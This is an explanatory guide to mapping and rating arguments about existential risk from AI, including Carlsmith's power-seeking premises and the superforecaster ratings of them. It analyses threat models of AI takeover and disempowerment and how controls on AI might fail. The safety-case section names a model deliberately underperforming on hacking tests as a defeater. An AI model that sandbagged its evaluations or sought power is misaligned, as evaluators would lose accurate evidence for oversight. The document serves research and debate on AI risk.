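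To apply the Rabbit Rule, take the terms of the conclusion one at a time. "Superintelligent AI" is in P1. "Existential risk" is in neither premise. P1 comes closest, but the weather is out of human control as well, and nobody expects it to end the species. Under Holding Hands, "out of human control" appears only in P1 and "goals" only in P2. The missing premise therefore has to connect control and goals to existential risk. The quickest repair is "a superintelligent AI that is out of human control and could have any goals poses an existential risk". That passes both checks, but it just repeats the argument as a single sentence. Two smaller premises are more useful:

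- P3. Some possible goals are at odds with human existence.
- P4. A superintelligent AI that is out of human control and could have a goal at odds with human existence poses an existential risk.

*Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?*, a forum post by one of the paper's two authors, spells out the step in terms of goals at odds with human existence. P3 is hard to deny, so the argument depends mostly on P4, which infers a risk from what an AI could want. Someone who expects training to give almost every system decent goals can accept P1 to P3 and still think the danger negligible. Others will object that conflicting goals needn't lead to destruction, since between states they usually don't. Philosophers are debating a similar step. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025) sort the ways humanity might survive AI and argue that each faces challenges. Svarc (2025),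 in *Defending Alignment*, replies that they have not substantiated their claim that extremely powerful AI systems will engage in destructive conflict with humanity.

The discussion so far has treated "superintelligent" and "intelligence" as the same term, which may be a mistake. Müller and Cannon think that P1 is about general intelligence, meaning abilities far beyond people's in virtually every domain, and that P2 is about instrumental intelligence, meaning skill at reaching whatever goal one has. They think each premise is true when read this way, but that the two then can't be used together to support a conclusion. If both are about general intelligence, P2 becomes doubtful, because a system better than people at everything should also be better at reflecting on its goals, and might revise them on ethical grounds. If both are about instrumental intelligence, P1 becomes doubtful, because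 game-playing programs already beat every human at chess and Go but can't do anything else, and it is unclear how such a system would threaten anyone.

A check that only matches words misses this. If the group gives each meaning its own label and runs the checks again, Holding Hands fails, because nothing now connects P1 to P2. The missing premise is something like "a generally intelligent system can keep any goal, however much it reflects". The group can add this premise to the map and debate it directly, instead of arguing about the meaning of "intelligence". Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, defends a view close to that premise. He argues that a system considering whether to change its goal needs a standard for comparing goals, and the standard it has is its present goal. An AI built to maximise paperclips would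 ask which choice leads to more paperclips, and would almost always keep its goal. Häggström allows exceptions, such as when a stronger AI offers it a mountain of paperclips to switch goals, and he leaves some questions about objective moral truth unsettled.

### An argument that the worry is a distraction

Critics often say that talk of existential risk distracts from the harm AI already does. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* reconstructs this Distraction Argument from editorials, blog posts and interviews:

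- D1. Discussion of existential risk from AI has four effects: (a) more hype and investment; (b) technology executives dominate policy debates and advocate self-regulation; (c) AI companies frame public debate around future risks; (d) political leaders aim legislation at future AI.
- D2. If the discussion has these effects, it distracts from addressing the real harms AI causes today.
- C. The discussion distracts from addressing the real harms AI causes today.

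This passes both checks immediately, but only because D2 has the form "if the reasons hold, so does the conclusion". A premise like that satisfies the rules for any argument whatever. To learn something, the group has to run the checks on the step inside D2, from each effect to the distraction:

| Effect | Term that appears only once | Implicit premise |
|---|---|---|
| (a) More investment in AI | "investment" | Money invested in AI would otherwise have helped to address today's harms |
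| (b) Executives dominate policy debates | "executives" | Executives who dominate a debate steer it away from today's harms |
| (c) Companies frame debate around future risks | "future risks" | Attention to future risks reduces attention to today's harms |
| (d) Leaders aim legislation at future AI | "legislation" | Legislatures that act on future AI do less about today's harms |

All but (b) assume that some resource is fixed, whether money, attention or legislative time. The paper doubts that this holds in general. Investment could pay for both kinds of work, and rules against current harms may also lower existential risk. It acknowledges some trade-offs, since removing bias from training data could be a priority for reducing current harms but useless for preventing extinction. It also cites evidence that interest in AI ethics grew or held steady while discussion of extinction spread. A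 critic could answer that interest would have grown faster without that discussion, and a search trend can't show whether it would have.

People who make this argument usually want to conclude more than C. A *Nature* editorial that the paper discusses calls for a shift of focus from existential risks to actual ones. That is a conclusion about what people should do, but the word "should" doesn't appear in D1, D2 or C. The missing premise might be "people should talk less about anything that distracts from real harms today". That premise is false if the distraction is more important than the harms, and someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% will think it is. The critic therefore has to compare the two, which depends on how likely extinction is, the question the argument seemed to avoid.

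### Five kinds of gap

The remedy depends on what is missing:

| Gap | How to spot it | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Missing premise | A significant term fails one of the two checks | Write the most defensible premise that fits, and ask the argument's defenders to accept or replace it |
| Undefined term | People disagree over whether a particular case counts | Give each meaning its own label and run the checks again |
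| Claim without evidence | Somebody disputes a box that has no reason under it | Ask how anyone knows, and name a person to find out |
| Objection without reply | Nothing hangs below an objection | Ask the people it threatens for an answer, and mark it as open if they have none |
| Premise nobody owns | No participant will defend it | Ask for a replacement, and delete the premise if nobody offers one |

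"Goal-directed" is an example of a badly defined term. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, points out that customers will pay for systems that pursue objectives on their own, which is a reason to expect goal-directed AI. But the argument for catastrophe needs systems that are goal-directed in a stronger sense. They must always take the action that best serves a single measure of value, which gives them a reason to control anything that might help. A household robot could keep a home tidy by following a vast number of reflexes, without ever looking for new ways to make homes tidier. So evidence that companies will build useful robots is not yet a reason to expect dangerous ones.

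Reasoning Lab's *Argument Maps the Rules* (2013) says that every claim on a map should have a reason under it that answers "How do we know?" A group that followed this rule literally would never finish, because each reason is itself a claim. The rule works better if the group applies it only to boxes that someone disputes. D1(a) is one such box. Funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but *Examining Popular Arguments* finds no evidence that talk of extinction caused the increase. The release of ChatGPT would explain both the increase in funding and the talk of extinction.

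An objection without a reply is easy to overrate. Grace says that someone may already have filled the gaps on her list in work she hasn't read. For each gap, she describes what the world might look like if it turns out to matter. For example, if the term "goal-directed" obscures a real difference between systems, there might be AI systems that plan how to make Walmart profitable but never try to take control of anything else. A group can do the same for its open objections, so that it knows what evidence to watch for. In *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, Jenner and Treutlein (2022) argue point by point that existing work already deals with her objections or that a slightly different version of the argument avoids them.

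Premises that nobody has endorsed usually appear when one person reconstructs another's argument. *Examining Popular Arguments* states that it does not attribute its premises to any of the critics it cites. This is a reasonable way to test a line of thought, but critics may not recognise the argument as their own. For example, the AI researcher Timnit Gebru questions the credibility of people who praise AI's potential and then warn of its dangers. She could make that objection even if attention were unlimited, so refuting the premise that attention is fixed does not answer her.

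### Which arguments survive the objections

Once replies have replies, it gets hard to see which objections are still standing. In 1995 the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung published a way to calculate it. In Dung's frameworks, as Hahn and colleagues describe them, each node is a whole argument and each arrow is an attack. There are no supporting links and no strengths. Dung counts a set of arguments as admissible if it meets two conditions:

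1. No argument in the set attacks another argument in it.
2. Whenever an argument outside the set attacks a member, some member of the set attacks it back.

A preferred extension is an admissible set that nobody can enlarge without breaking these conditions. Roughly, it is a position someone could hold against every objection on the map.

The philosopher David Chalmers's argument for a "singularity" is a good test. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) defines AI as artificial intelligence of at least human level, AI+ as more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ as at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He argues that there will be AI before long, that AI will soon lead to AI+, and that AI+ will soon lead to AI++. He calls the last step the amplification premise. The idea is that a system smarter than its designers can design one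 smarter still, which can do the same.

For this to work, more intelligence has to bring a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers calls this the proportionality thesis and thinks it is the most promising claim for an opponent to challenge. Perhaps a 10% gain in intelligence leads to only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Then no system would ever be more than about 21% more intelligent than the starting system. If each generation gained 10%, the 49th would be more than 100 times as intelligent as the starting system.

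That gives three nodes:

- A: the amplification premise.
- D: the diminishing-returns objection, which attacks A.
- P: the proportionality thesis, which attacks D.

Nothing attacks P, so P is accepted. P defeats D, which leaves A with no attacker, so A is accepted too. The only preferred extension is {P, A}.

Someone who believes in diminishing returns will say this is unfair, because D contradicts P just as much as P contradicts D. So the mapper adds an arrow from D to P. The map now has two preferred extensions, {P, A} and {D}. Each set defends its members against every attack on the map, and the calculation doesn't favor either one.

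*Arguing about Artificial Intelligence*, an undated exercise in mapping this debate, shows how easily adding an argument can change the result. When the amplification premise and the objections to it are on an equal footing, the map has two extensions. Chalmers replies to each objection, for instance that AI+ systems will greatly value creating better ones and that nobody is likely to keep up preventive measures for long. Adding his replies leaves only one extension, which includes the premise. The exercise then adds the "complexity brake", roughly the idea that each advance in understanding intelligence makes the next one harder. As an attack on the proportionality thesis, this reverses the result. But Chalmers might answer that the brake is just another diminishing-returns argument, which would bring back the two extensions.

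A group shouldn't use such a result to settle a debate, because whoever adds the last unanswered objection wins and every attack counts as fully successful, however weak it is. The calculation is more useful for finding the reply on which everything else depends. Here that reply is the proportionality thesis, and the group can resolve the deadlock only by examining the reasons for and against it.

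Chalmers also answers people who think "intelligence" is too vague a term by rewriting the argument without it. Suppose that some ability G, such as programming, improves a system's power to build systems with more of G. Suppose also that people can build a system with more of G than they have, and that G correlates with another ability, H, that people care about. If nothing intervenes, both G and H will explode. This version needs an explicit premise linking G to H, which was hidden in the word "intelligence". Chalmers finds such a link more plausible for the capacity to do science than for the capacity to be happy. A group stuck on a definition could also try rewriting its argument without the disputed term.

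### How safety engineers look for defeaters

Chalmers adds the condition "absent defeaters" to each premise. By defeaters he means disasters, bans or a lack of motivation that stop intelligent systems from creating others. Safety engineers use the word for reasons to doubt an argument. They look for defeaters in safety cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Industries such as nuclear power have used safety cases for decades, and AI developers have begun to adopt them.

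A safety case looks much like an argument map with "this system is safe enough" at the top. In a workshop, people who reject the conclusion supply the objections, but the team that writes a safety case usually wants it to succeed. Somebody therefore has to ask how each box could be wrong, even if no one believes that it is. These objections, called defeaters, can be reasons to think a claim false, to distrust the evidence, or to doubt that the conclusion follows even if the evidence is sound.

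Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, show how a developer could argue that a model lacks dangerous hacking abilities. The developer identifies ways in which someone could use the model to cause serious harm, chooses test tasks that stand in for them, decides how to run the tests and reports the results. If the model does badly enough, the developer concludes that its hacking abilities pose no unacceptable risk. A reviewer of such a case might write down these defeaters:

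- *Against the claim:* an outside user has already carried out one of the attacks with the model's help.
- *Against the evidence:* the testers gave the model poor tools or too few attempts, or the model did badly on purpose.
- *Against the inference:* the tasks leave out a kind of attack at which the model is better.

Each of them calls for different work. More attempts and better tools would answer part of the objection to the evidence, but repeating the same tasks would not test a kind of attack that they leave out.

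The reviewer then has to decide how much confidence is left. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried this on an argument about hacking ability. They found it hard to put a number on confidence, though the attempt improved the argument. They also propose a way for developers to decide which defeaters to investigate first, and a Delphi procedure in which language models, instead of experts, estimate the probabilities of the lowest-level claims. This should make the estimates easier to reproduce, but it won't make them accurate if the models share blind spots.

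### Would another analyst find the same gaps?

Experts who map an argument probably won't find every missing premise, undefined term and unanswered objection. Analysts can reasonably reconstruct the same text in different ways, so Hahn and colleagues would judge a map by whether it suits its purpose. The choice of reconstruction matters most for gaps, because whether a premise is missing depends on it.

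The gaps that mappers find can depend on which version of an argument they use. Müller and Cannon set out to state the basic case for existential risk from AI, and so did Grace. Müller and Cannon's version uses "intelligence" in two senses. Grace's version has three main claims and depends on whether AI systems will be goal-directed, so its vague term is "goal-directed". *Arguing about Artificial Intelligence* notes that Müller and Cannon also left out instrumental convergence, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom had used as a premise in his version. Restoring that premise makes it easier to see why an AI with a harmless-sounding goal might come into conflict with people. Sometimes the gap is only in the version a reader encountered. A critic writing for IEET, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, complained that Chalmers refused in a talk to define AI, AI+ or AI++, but his paper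 defines all three.

Organisers can allow for this by having two analysts search the same map separately. If both report the same gap, it is unlikely to be one person's quirk. If only one does, the group can ask the argument's defenders whether they rely on the missing premise. The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many gaps remain. Suppose the first analyst finds ten gaps and the second finds eight, including four of the first analyst's ten. If the second analyst also found 40% of all the gaps, the total is 8 ÷ 0.4 = 20. Together they have found 14, so about six remain. This is probably an underestimate, because some gaps are hard for everyone to see.

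It is also unclear how much the diagram itself helps. Grace found her gaps in an ordinary numbered outline, and Müller and Cannon needed only two premises and a conclusion. Writing the claims out separately may provide most of the benefit, at least for short arguments.

Checks on the map cannot find every omission. The Rabbit Rule and Holding Hands work only on words that are already there. Applying them to Müller and Cannon's argument will never reveal the possibility that terrorists use AI to design a pathogen, because no box mentions anything like it. Outsiders with different knowledge may help. So may starting from the opposite conclusion, as Cappelen and colleagues do when they ask how humanity might survive. AI might never become extremely powerful, its goals might keep it from destroying humanity, or people might reliably detect and disable the systems that would destroy it. A group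 that writes these possibilities at the top of an empty page and asks for reasons under each may think of something that no member had considered before the meeting.

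## Locating the contested premises with ratings

A finished map shows which claims support which, but not who believes them. Each expert therefore privately gives every claim a credence, the probability they assign to its being true, and the organiser compares the ratings claim by claim. Experts who disagree about the conclusion may agree about most of the claims, in which case the group can focus on the few they dispute.

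On the small map about loss of control, asking experts only how likely C is would mix their doubts about the premises with their doubts about the inference. They should also answer "If P1, P2 and P3 are all true, how likely is C?" The answer is a conditional credence, and an engineer who trusts the off switch would give a low one. In a chain of premises, experts rate each premise after the first on the assumption that the earlier ones are true.

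### Accepted, doubted, split or unsure

Two numbers per box are enough for a first sort. One is the median. The other is the spread, meaning the width of the middle half of the ratings. With eight experts, that is the median of the top four ratings minus the median of the bottom four. Here are four boxes with invented ratings:

| State of the group | Ratings (%) | Median | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
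| All accept the premise | 85, 90, 90, 90, 90, 95, 95, 95 | 90 | 5 |
| All doubt it | 3, 5, 5, 5, 5, 10, 10, 15 | 5 | 5 |
| The group splits | 5, 10, 10, 15, 85, 90, 90, 95 | 50 | 80 |
| Everyone is unsure | 40, 45, 45, 50, 50, 55, 55, 60 | 50 | 10 |

The split group and the unsure group have the same median and average, so a report that published only averages would make them look identical. But the split group has something to argue about, because each half thinks the other has made a mistake, whereas the unsure group has no dispute and would do better to look for evidence.

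The spread can miss a lone dissenter. If seven experts say 90% and one says 1%, the spread is zero, even though the eighth expert may be the only one who has noticed a flaw. With a dozen experts, the organiser can plot every rating. A gap measured in percentage points can also look too small near zero. Ratings of 0.1% and 1% are less than a point apart, but in a chain they make a tenfold difference to the conclusion, so it helps to divide the upper figure by the lower one as well as subtract.

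### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-documented ratings of a shared AI risk argument began with Carlsmith (2021), *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* The report is about "APS" systems. These systems have *advanced* capabilities, outperforming the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy or persuasion. They *plan*, using a model of the world to choose actions that further their objectives. They are also *strategically* aware, meaning their models represent fairly accurately what they would gain from having power over people.

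Each premise has a deadline of 2070 and supposes that the earlier ones are true. Carlsmith's 2021 credences are in brackets:

1. *Timelines (65%).* It becomes possible and financially feasible to build APS systems.
2. *Incentives (80%).* There are strong incentives to build and deploy them. Carlsmith's main doubt is that collections of specialised tools might do the same work.
3. *Alignment difficulty (40%).* It is much harder to build APS systems that would never seek power in unintended ways once deployed than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy. Carlsmith expects testing to reveal many such problems in advance.
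4. *High-impact failures (65%).* Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and together do, say, more than $1 trillion of damage. Against this, people will probably have seen smaller failures first and have good reasons to prevent larger ones.
5. *Disempowerment (40%).* This power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. A trillion dollars is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, so there is a long way to go from premise 4.
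6. *Catastrophe (95%).* The loss of power is an existential catastrophe.

The product is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051, or about 5%. Carlsmith would add one or two percentage points for power-seeking that causes a catastrophe without meeting all six premises. Low and high values for the premises gave results from about 1% to about 40%, and Carlsmith's central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on mood.

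In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10%. The note announcing this gives no new ratings for the individual premises, so readers can't tell which ones changed.

### Where the reviewers and superforecasters divide

Open Philanthropy, which employed Carlsmith, asked a range of people to review the report. Carlsmith's *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* collects reviews by the twelve people who agreed to publish theirs, including philosophers, AI safety researchers and forecasters, and summarises their probabilities and objections. Carlsmith had already fixed the premises. The reviewers answered a questionnaire separately and in writing, and Carlsmith replied to some of them in the text.

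The forecasting company Good Judgment later gave much the same questionnaire to 21 superforecasters, generalist forecasters with unusually accurate track records. Open Philanthropy recommended a contract of $231,000 for the work. The superforecasters first answered alone in September 2022. They then discussed the questions on a shared platform, where other superforecasters joined them, and the group gave its final forecasts in May 2023. Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023) reports the results.

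The table gives medians in per cent, with the range of the middle half of the ratings in brackets. The reviewers' column covers the nine who gave a definite figure for every premise.

| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Nine reviewers | Superforecasters alone, 2022 | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Timelines | 65 | 65 (55–75) | 67.5 (35–90) | 80 |
| 2. Incentives | 80 | 80 (50–80) | 85 (70–95) | 90 |
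| 3. Alignment difficulty | 40 | 65 (40–75) | 50 (39–70) | 58 |
| 4. High-impact failures | 65 | 63 (40–80) | 30 (5–50) | 25 |
| 5. Disempowerment | 40 | 50 (30–80) | 13.5 (1–30) | 5 |
| 6. Catastrophe | 95 | 90 (75–98) | 76.5 (20–98) | 40 |
| Overall | 5 | 3.5 (0.5–12) | 0.3 | 1 |

The reviewers disagreed most about disempowerment, with a spread of 50 points. The philosopher David Thorstad gave it 0.5% and the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo gave it 95%. High-impact failures had the next largest spread, at 40 points. The reviewers disagreed least about timelines and whether disempowerment would be a catastrophe.

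The superforecasters, working alone, split most widely on that last question, about catastrophe. Of the 20 who gave a usable figure, seven said 20% or less and eleven said 75% or more. Carlsmith regards this premise as largely a matter of philosophy and ethics, which is a reason not to defer to forecasters on it. Measured by ratio, however, the superforecasters split more widely on disempowerment. The upper end of the middle half of their estimates was about thirty times the lower end, compared with about five times for catastrophe. A group that wants to understand its differences should discuss both premises. If it mainly wants to know why members' final numbers are so far apart, disempowerment matters more.

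The superforecasters in May 2023 gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith did to the first three premises and much lower ones to the last three. They also put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 40%, half the figure they gave for APS systems by the same date. Both estimates could be consistent because the definitions differ, but Carlsmith wonders whether they differ enough to explain the gap. A facilitator who saw two such ratings would want to ask participants what they thought the terms meant.

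Carlsmith moved only somewhat towards the superforecasters. Their written arguments had not been very persuasive, their record on such long-term questions is less proven, and Carlsmith's estimate had already accounted for the many thoughtful people who think AI risk is lower.

The superforecasters' first ratings and some of the reviews predate ChatGPT. The raters do not appear to have published newer ratings of all six premises, so the table can't show what they think now.

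### How much of a disagreement each premise carries

Suppose two people, A and B, rate the same chain of *n* premises. Call A's conditional credences a₁ to aₙ and B's b₁ to bₙ. Each person's probability for the conclusion, P_A or P_B, is the product of their own credences. The ratio of the two conclusions is therefore the product of the ratios for the individual premises. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

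ln(P_A / P_B) = ln(a₁/b₁) + ln(a₂/b₂) + … + ln(aₙ/bₙ)

Each term is one premise's contribution to the disagreement. Two reviewers with complete rows, the forecaster Eli Lifland and Leopold Aschenbrenner, differ by a factor of about 58. Lifland's ratings multiply to 30% and Aschenbrenner's to 0.52%.

| Premise | Lifland (%) | Aschenbrenner (%) | Ratio | ln(ratio) | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
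| Timelines | 65 | 25 | 2.60 | 0.96 | 24% |
| Incentives | 90 | 80 | 1.13 | 0.12 | 3% |
| Alignment difficulty | 75 | 40 | 1.88 | 0.63 | 15% |
| High-impact failures | 90 | 65 | 1.38 | 0.33 | 8% |
| Disempowerment | 80 | 20 | 4.00 | 1.39 | 34% |
| Catastrophe | 95 | 50 | 1.90 | 0.64 | 16% |
| All six | 30 | 0.52 | 58 | 4.06 | 100% |

Disempowerment accounts for about a third of the gap, timelines for about a quarter, and incentives for hardly any. If these two met for an hour, they should probably start with disempowerment.

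Aschenbrenner (2021), in *Alignment report reviewer questions*, explains the low rating. Individuals, companies and countries often have bad aims, but competition keeps them in check, and rival AI systems should do the same to an AI that misbehaves. The US Navy could also stop shipments of computer chips to such a system, or missiles could destroy its data centres. Carlsmith replies that rivalry between AI systems would not be enough. Humans keep one another in check and no single human has taken over the world, but chimpanzees have still lost power to humans as a whole. He thinks the outcome depends on whether people, with the tools they control, can remain competitive with the AI systems they don't control.

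The decomposition can also correct people's accounts of where they disagree. Aschenbrenner names two main disagreements with Carlsmith's report, one over whether people could correct a misbehaving AI (which bears mostly on disempowerment) and the other over catastrophe. But in the two men's ratings, timelines account for 42% of the gap, disempowerment for 30% and catastrophe for 28%.

Aschenbrenner and Carlsmith gave the other three premises the same ratings, so those premises contribute nothing to the difference between their overall estimates. This could be real agreement, but the reviewers had seen Carlsmith's numbers in his report, and four of the eleven who rated the incentives premise gave the same 80% that he did. Some of them may have adopted his figure because they had no strong view of their own. Rohin Shah avoided this problem in the Alignment Newsletter by rating the argument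 without looking at Carlsmith's numbers. Shah got 3%, then raised it to about 4% after deciding that the rating for premise 4 was too low. Workshop organisers should also collect ratings before anyone sees the author's.

The shares depend on how the author divided the argument. If Carlsmith had merged premises 4 and 5, the merged premise would account for 42% of the gap between Lifland and Aschenbrenner. The formula also fails when someone assigns a premise a probability of zero, as one superforecaster did for disempowerment.

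### The same number for different reasons

Two reviewers put the overall risk at about 2%: the philosopher David Wallace, and an anonymous software engineer on an AI research team.

| Premise | Wallace (%) | Anonymous engineer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 10 | 90 |
| Incentives | 80 | 50 |
| Alignment difficulty | 30 | 80 |
| High-impact failures | 95 | 10 |
| Disempowerment | 75 | 90 |
| Catastrophe | no rating | 70 |

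Wallace and the engineer have similar final numbers but disagree about the premises. Wallace doubts that APS systems will arrive by 2070, whereas the engineer expects them but thinks that early warnings will prevent serious failures. In the decomposition, the terms for timelines and high-impact failures are −2.20 and +2.25, so they almost cancel out. If someone built an APS system tomorrow and the reviewers' other ratings stayed the same, Wallace's figure would rise from about 2% to 17%, while the engineer's would barely change.

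The same thing can happen within a single box. Aschenbrenner gave 50% to catastrophe partly because AI systems that escaped correction might have values only slightly different from ours, or even better ones. Someone else might give the same rating because the systems might be conscious and happy, whatever their values. New evidence about AI consciousness would matter only to the second person. An organiser can catch such differences by asking for a one-sentence reason with each rating.

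If people give several reasons for doubting one box, the mapper should probably split it. Premise 5 is a good candidate. Carlsmith has since returned to this part of the argument, and *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* stresses how much the classic case for AI risk depends on AI systems being able to take over very easily, by many different paths. That assumption could be its own box on the map, with Aschenbrenner's points about competition and computer chips as objections below it.

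### Why a group's medians don't multiply

It is tempting to take the median rating for each premise, multiply the medians and present the result as the group's conclusion. But the result can be a number that few members believe. Here is an invented example with two premises:

| | Premise 1 | Premise 2, if 1 is true | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 90% | 10% | 9% |
| Expert B | 10% | 90% | 9% |
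| Expert C | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Median | 50% | 50% | 9% |

Multiplying the two premise medians gives 25%, but the median conclusion is 9%. A and B each strongly doubt a different premise, so neither doubt affects the medians. The product can also be too low. If the three experts rated the premises 100% and 20%, 20% and 100%, and 20% and 20%, the medians would multiply to 4%, while the median conclusion would be 20%.

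In the published ratings, multiplying the median premise ratings gives a different result from taking the median conclusion. The nine reviewers' premise medians multiply to 9.6%, nearly three times their median conclusion of 3.5%. The superforecasters' medians from 2022 multiply to 0.9%, against a median conclusion of 0.3%. In May 2023 the product was instead lower, at 0.2% against a median conclusion of 1%. A workshop should therefore calculate or collect each person's conclusion first, then take the median. The premise medians are still useful for describing opinion on each premise.

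### Does splitting an argument lower the answer?

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute put the chance of catastrophe at 77% or more and thinks Carlsmith's estimate of 5% is lower partly because of the method Carlsmith used. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares argues that people like to seem reasonably uncertain, so they give each step something like 50%. The answer then depends mostly on the number of steps. With *n* steps it tends towards 1 in 2ⁿ, which is 12.5% for three steps and about 1.6% for six, with Carlsmith's 5% in between. Soares noticed the effect in his own ratings, which came to 77% for a three-premise version of the argument and 69% for all six.

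Carlsmith anticipated part of this complaint and included the three-premise version in the report's appendix. The first premise is that APS systems arrive (65%). The second combines incentives with alignment difficulty (35%), and the third covers everything from deployment to catastrophe (20%). The product is again about 5%. This agreement is a weak defence, because Carlsmith tried to keep the two versions consistent and admits to being used to thinking in six premises.

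The better reply is that some claims do require several things to happen. Carlsmith's example is a prediction that lightning will strike you on New Year's Day while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery. Treating that as one event would hide how unlikely it is, so anyone estimating it should break it into parts. On this view, the skill is in dividing an argument where its uncertainties are separate. Carlsmith thinks that whether AI will arrive, whether alignment is hard and whether people will fail to cope are separate enough.

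There is a little evidence on whether multiplication distorts people's answers. Each reviewer also stated an overall probability. For eight of the nine reviewers with complete rows, it was within a percentage point of the product of their ratings, but this would also be true if they had simply multiplied. The exception was Kokotajlo, whose ratings multiply to 44% but who said 65%. The gap was proportionally much larger for two superforecasters. One gave 15% overall with ratings that multiply to 0.4%, and the other gave 5% with ratings that multiply to less than 0.01%. In all three cases the overall probability is higher than the product, as Soares would predict, though the two superforecasters may have misread a question.

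The objection matters less for a map meant to find disagreements. A shorter argument would reduce the bias but also the detail. The argument that Svarc discusses has only two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Aschenbrenner and the anonymous engineer would both reject the second premise, and nobody could see that they reject different steps of the longer argument. It makes sense to use many premises to locate disagreements, and to ask people to rate the conclusion separately, before they can multiply their ratings of the premises.

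### Imagining that the earlier premises are true

Conditional ratings are hard to give. Someone who thinks AI systems are very unlikely to cause a trillion dollars of damage has to imagine that they have, and then judge what would happen next. In that world, some of the person's other beliefs are probably wrong too. People who don't revise those beliefs will treat the premises as more independent than they are.

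The resulting error can be large. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that governments and companies will handle AI competently. Each of three steps towards disaster has a 10% chance if they do and a 90% chance if they don't. Each step then has a 50% chance overall, and multiplying the three gives 12.5%. But the first step would be strong evidence of incompetence, so the chance of the second step given the first is 82%, and the chance of the third given both is 89%. The correct probability of all three steps is 0.50 × 0.82 × 0.89, or about 36%.

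Soares makes the same point more generally. If the first few steps of a forecast come true, the forecaster probably understood something important about the situation, so ratings for the later steps should be more extreme. Carlsmith agrees, and was already thinking of raising the rating for premise 5 because people may often go on to lose control altogether in worlds with a trillion dollars of damage. Carlsmith proposes finding the underlying causes and making them premises. In the example above, "governments and companies handle AI incompetently" would get its own box, and the experts would rate the other steps with and without it. This is good advice for mappers too, though it doubles the number of questions about each step.

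### Conditions for success

Lifland objects to the direction of the argument. In a strategy board game, players look for positions from which they are likely to win. Lifland would have people approach AI the same way and ask how the world could reach a stable state in which nobody deploys AI systems that disempower humanity. Carlsmith's premises instead lead readers to picture one or a few systems and ask how likely those are to take over. That makes it easy to forget how many developers there may be. If each of 20 developers independently had a 5% chance of deploying a disastrous system, the chance that at least one would do so would be 64%.

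Carlsmith replies that a full account of success would be too broad for the report, since it would have to cover people misusing well-behaved AI, disappointing futures without any obvious catastrophe, and dangers unrelated to AI. Carlsmith accepts, however, that the report could have stressed more strongly that safety requires a state in which no one deploys such systems. Lifland answers that one can ask which states are stable enough to avoid catastrophe without asking which are best, and that seems right.

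Commenters have also complained about where the burden of proof lies. One reader of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* considered catastrophe the natural expectation unless something surprising happened, and so thought a figure of about 6% showed great confidence in safety. The format of a question can matter even more. According to a comment on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, members of the public estimated extinction risk as six orders of magnitude lower when asked for odds instead of percentages. The commenter did not know whether experts would do the same, but a workshop should at least use one format throughout.

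Carlsmith's appendix tries to balance the framing by restating the argument as a series of ways things could go well. Soares doesn't think this helps, because in that version humanity is safe if *any* of the premises about danger fails, so rating each of the six at 50% gives a 63 in 64 chance of survival. Soares argues that a fairer test would also list things that must *all* go right, and suggests at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem, and a competent research culture that takes alignment seriously. Someone trying to look reasonable might give these 50%, 75% and 60%, which makes the chance of survival 22.5%. Carlsmith found the exercise helpful but doubts that all three are necessary. For instance, humanity might survive with less than 20 years' warning.

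A workshop could have each expert rate both chains. An expert whose ratings imply 5% for catastrophe and 22.5% for survival leaves 72.5% unaccounted for, and has to decide whether the first chain requires too much for catastrophe or the second too much for survival.

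## Testing which disagreements drive the conclusion

Ratings show where a group disagrees, but even a sharp disagreement may not affect the conclusion. Two experts could argue about whether the US government will require safety tests for AI when neither would change their estimate of the chance of catastrophe either way. An organiser can check for this before the debate by asking each expert how likely catastrophe would be if the tests were required and how likely if they were not.

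### Cruxes and double cruxes

A crux is a question whose answer would change what a person believes about the conclusion. A double crux is a crux for both people in a disagreement. They answer it differently, and each would move towards the other's conclusion if they learned the other was right about it. Duncan Sabien wrote the best-known guide to finding double cruxes while at the Center for Applied Rationality, a training organisation in California. Each person lists the beliefs their view depends on, and the pair look for one that appears on both lists. They then discuss that belief instead of the conclusion.

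Conditional credences turn this into a test. If Q is the question and C the conclusion, a consistent person's credences satisfy

P(C) = P(Q) × P(C | Q) + P(not Q) × P(C | not Q)

If a person's two conditional credences are equal, Q is not a crux for them, however strongly they feel about it. Both examples in the table come from *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, and in both C is a catastrophe caused by AI. The first example treats the median answers of two groups as if they were two people's answers, and the second is invented.

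| | Testing: concerned | Testing: sceptic | Growth: Bob | Growth: Alice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of Q | 80% | 10% | 44% | 1% |
| C if Q is true | 21% | 0.10% | 90% | 90% |
| C if Q is false | 21% | 0.10% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| C overall | 21% | 0.10% | 40% | 1% |

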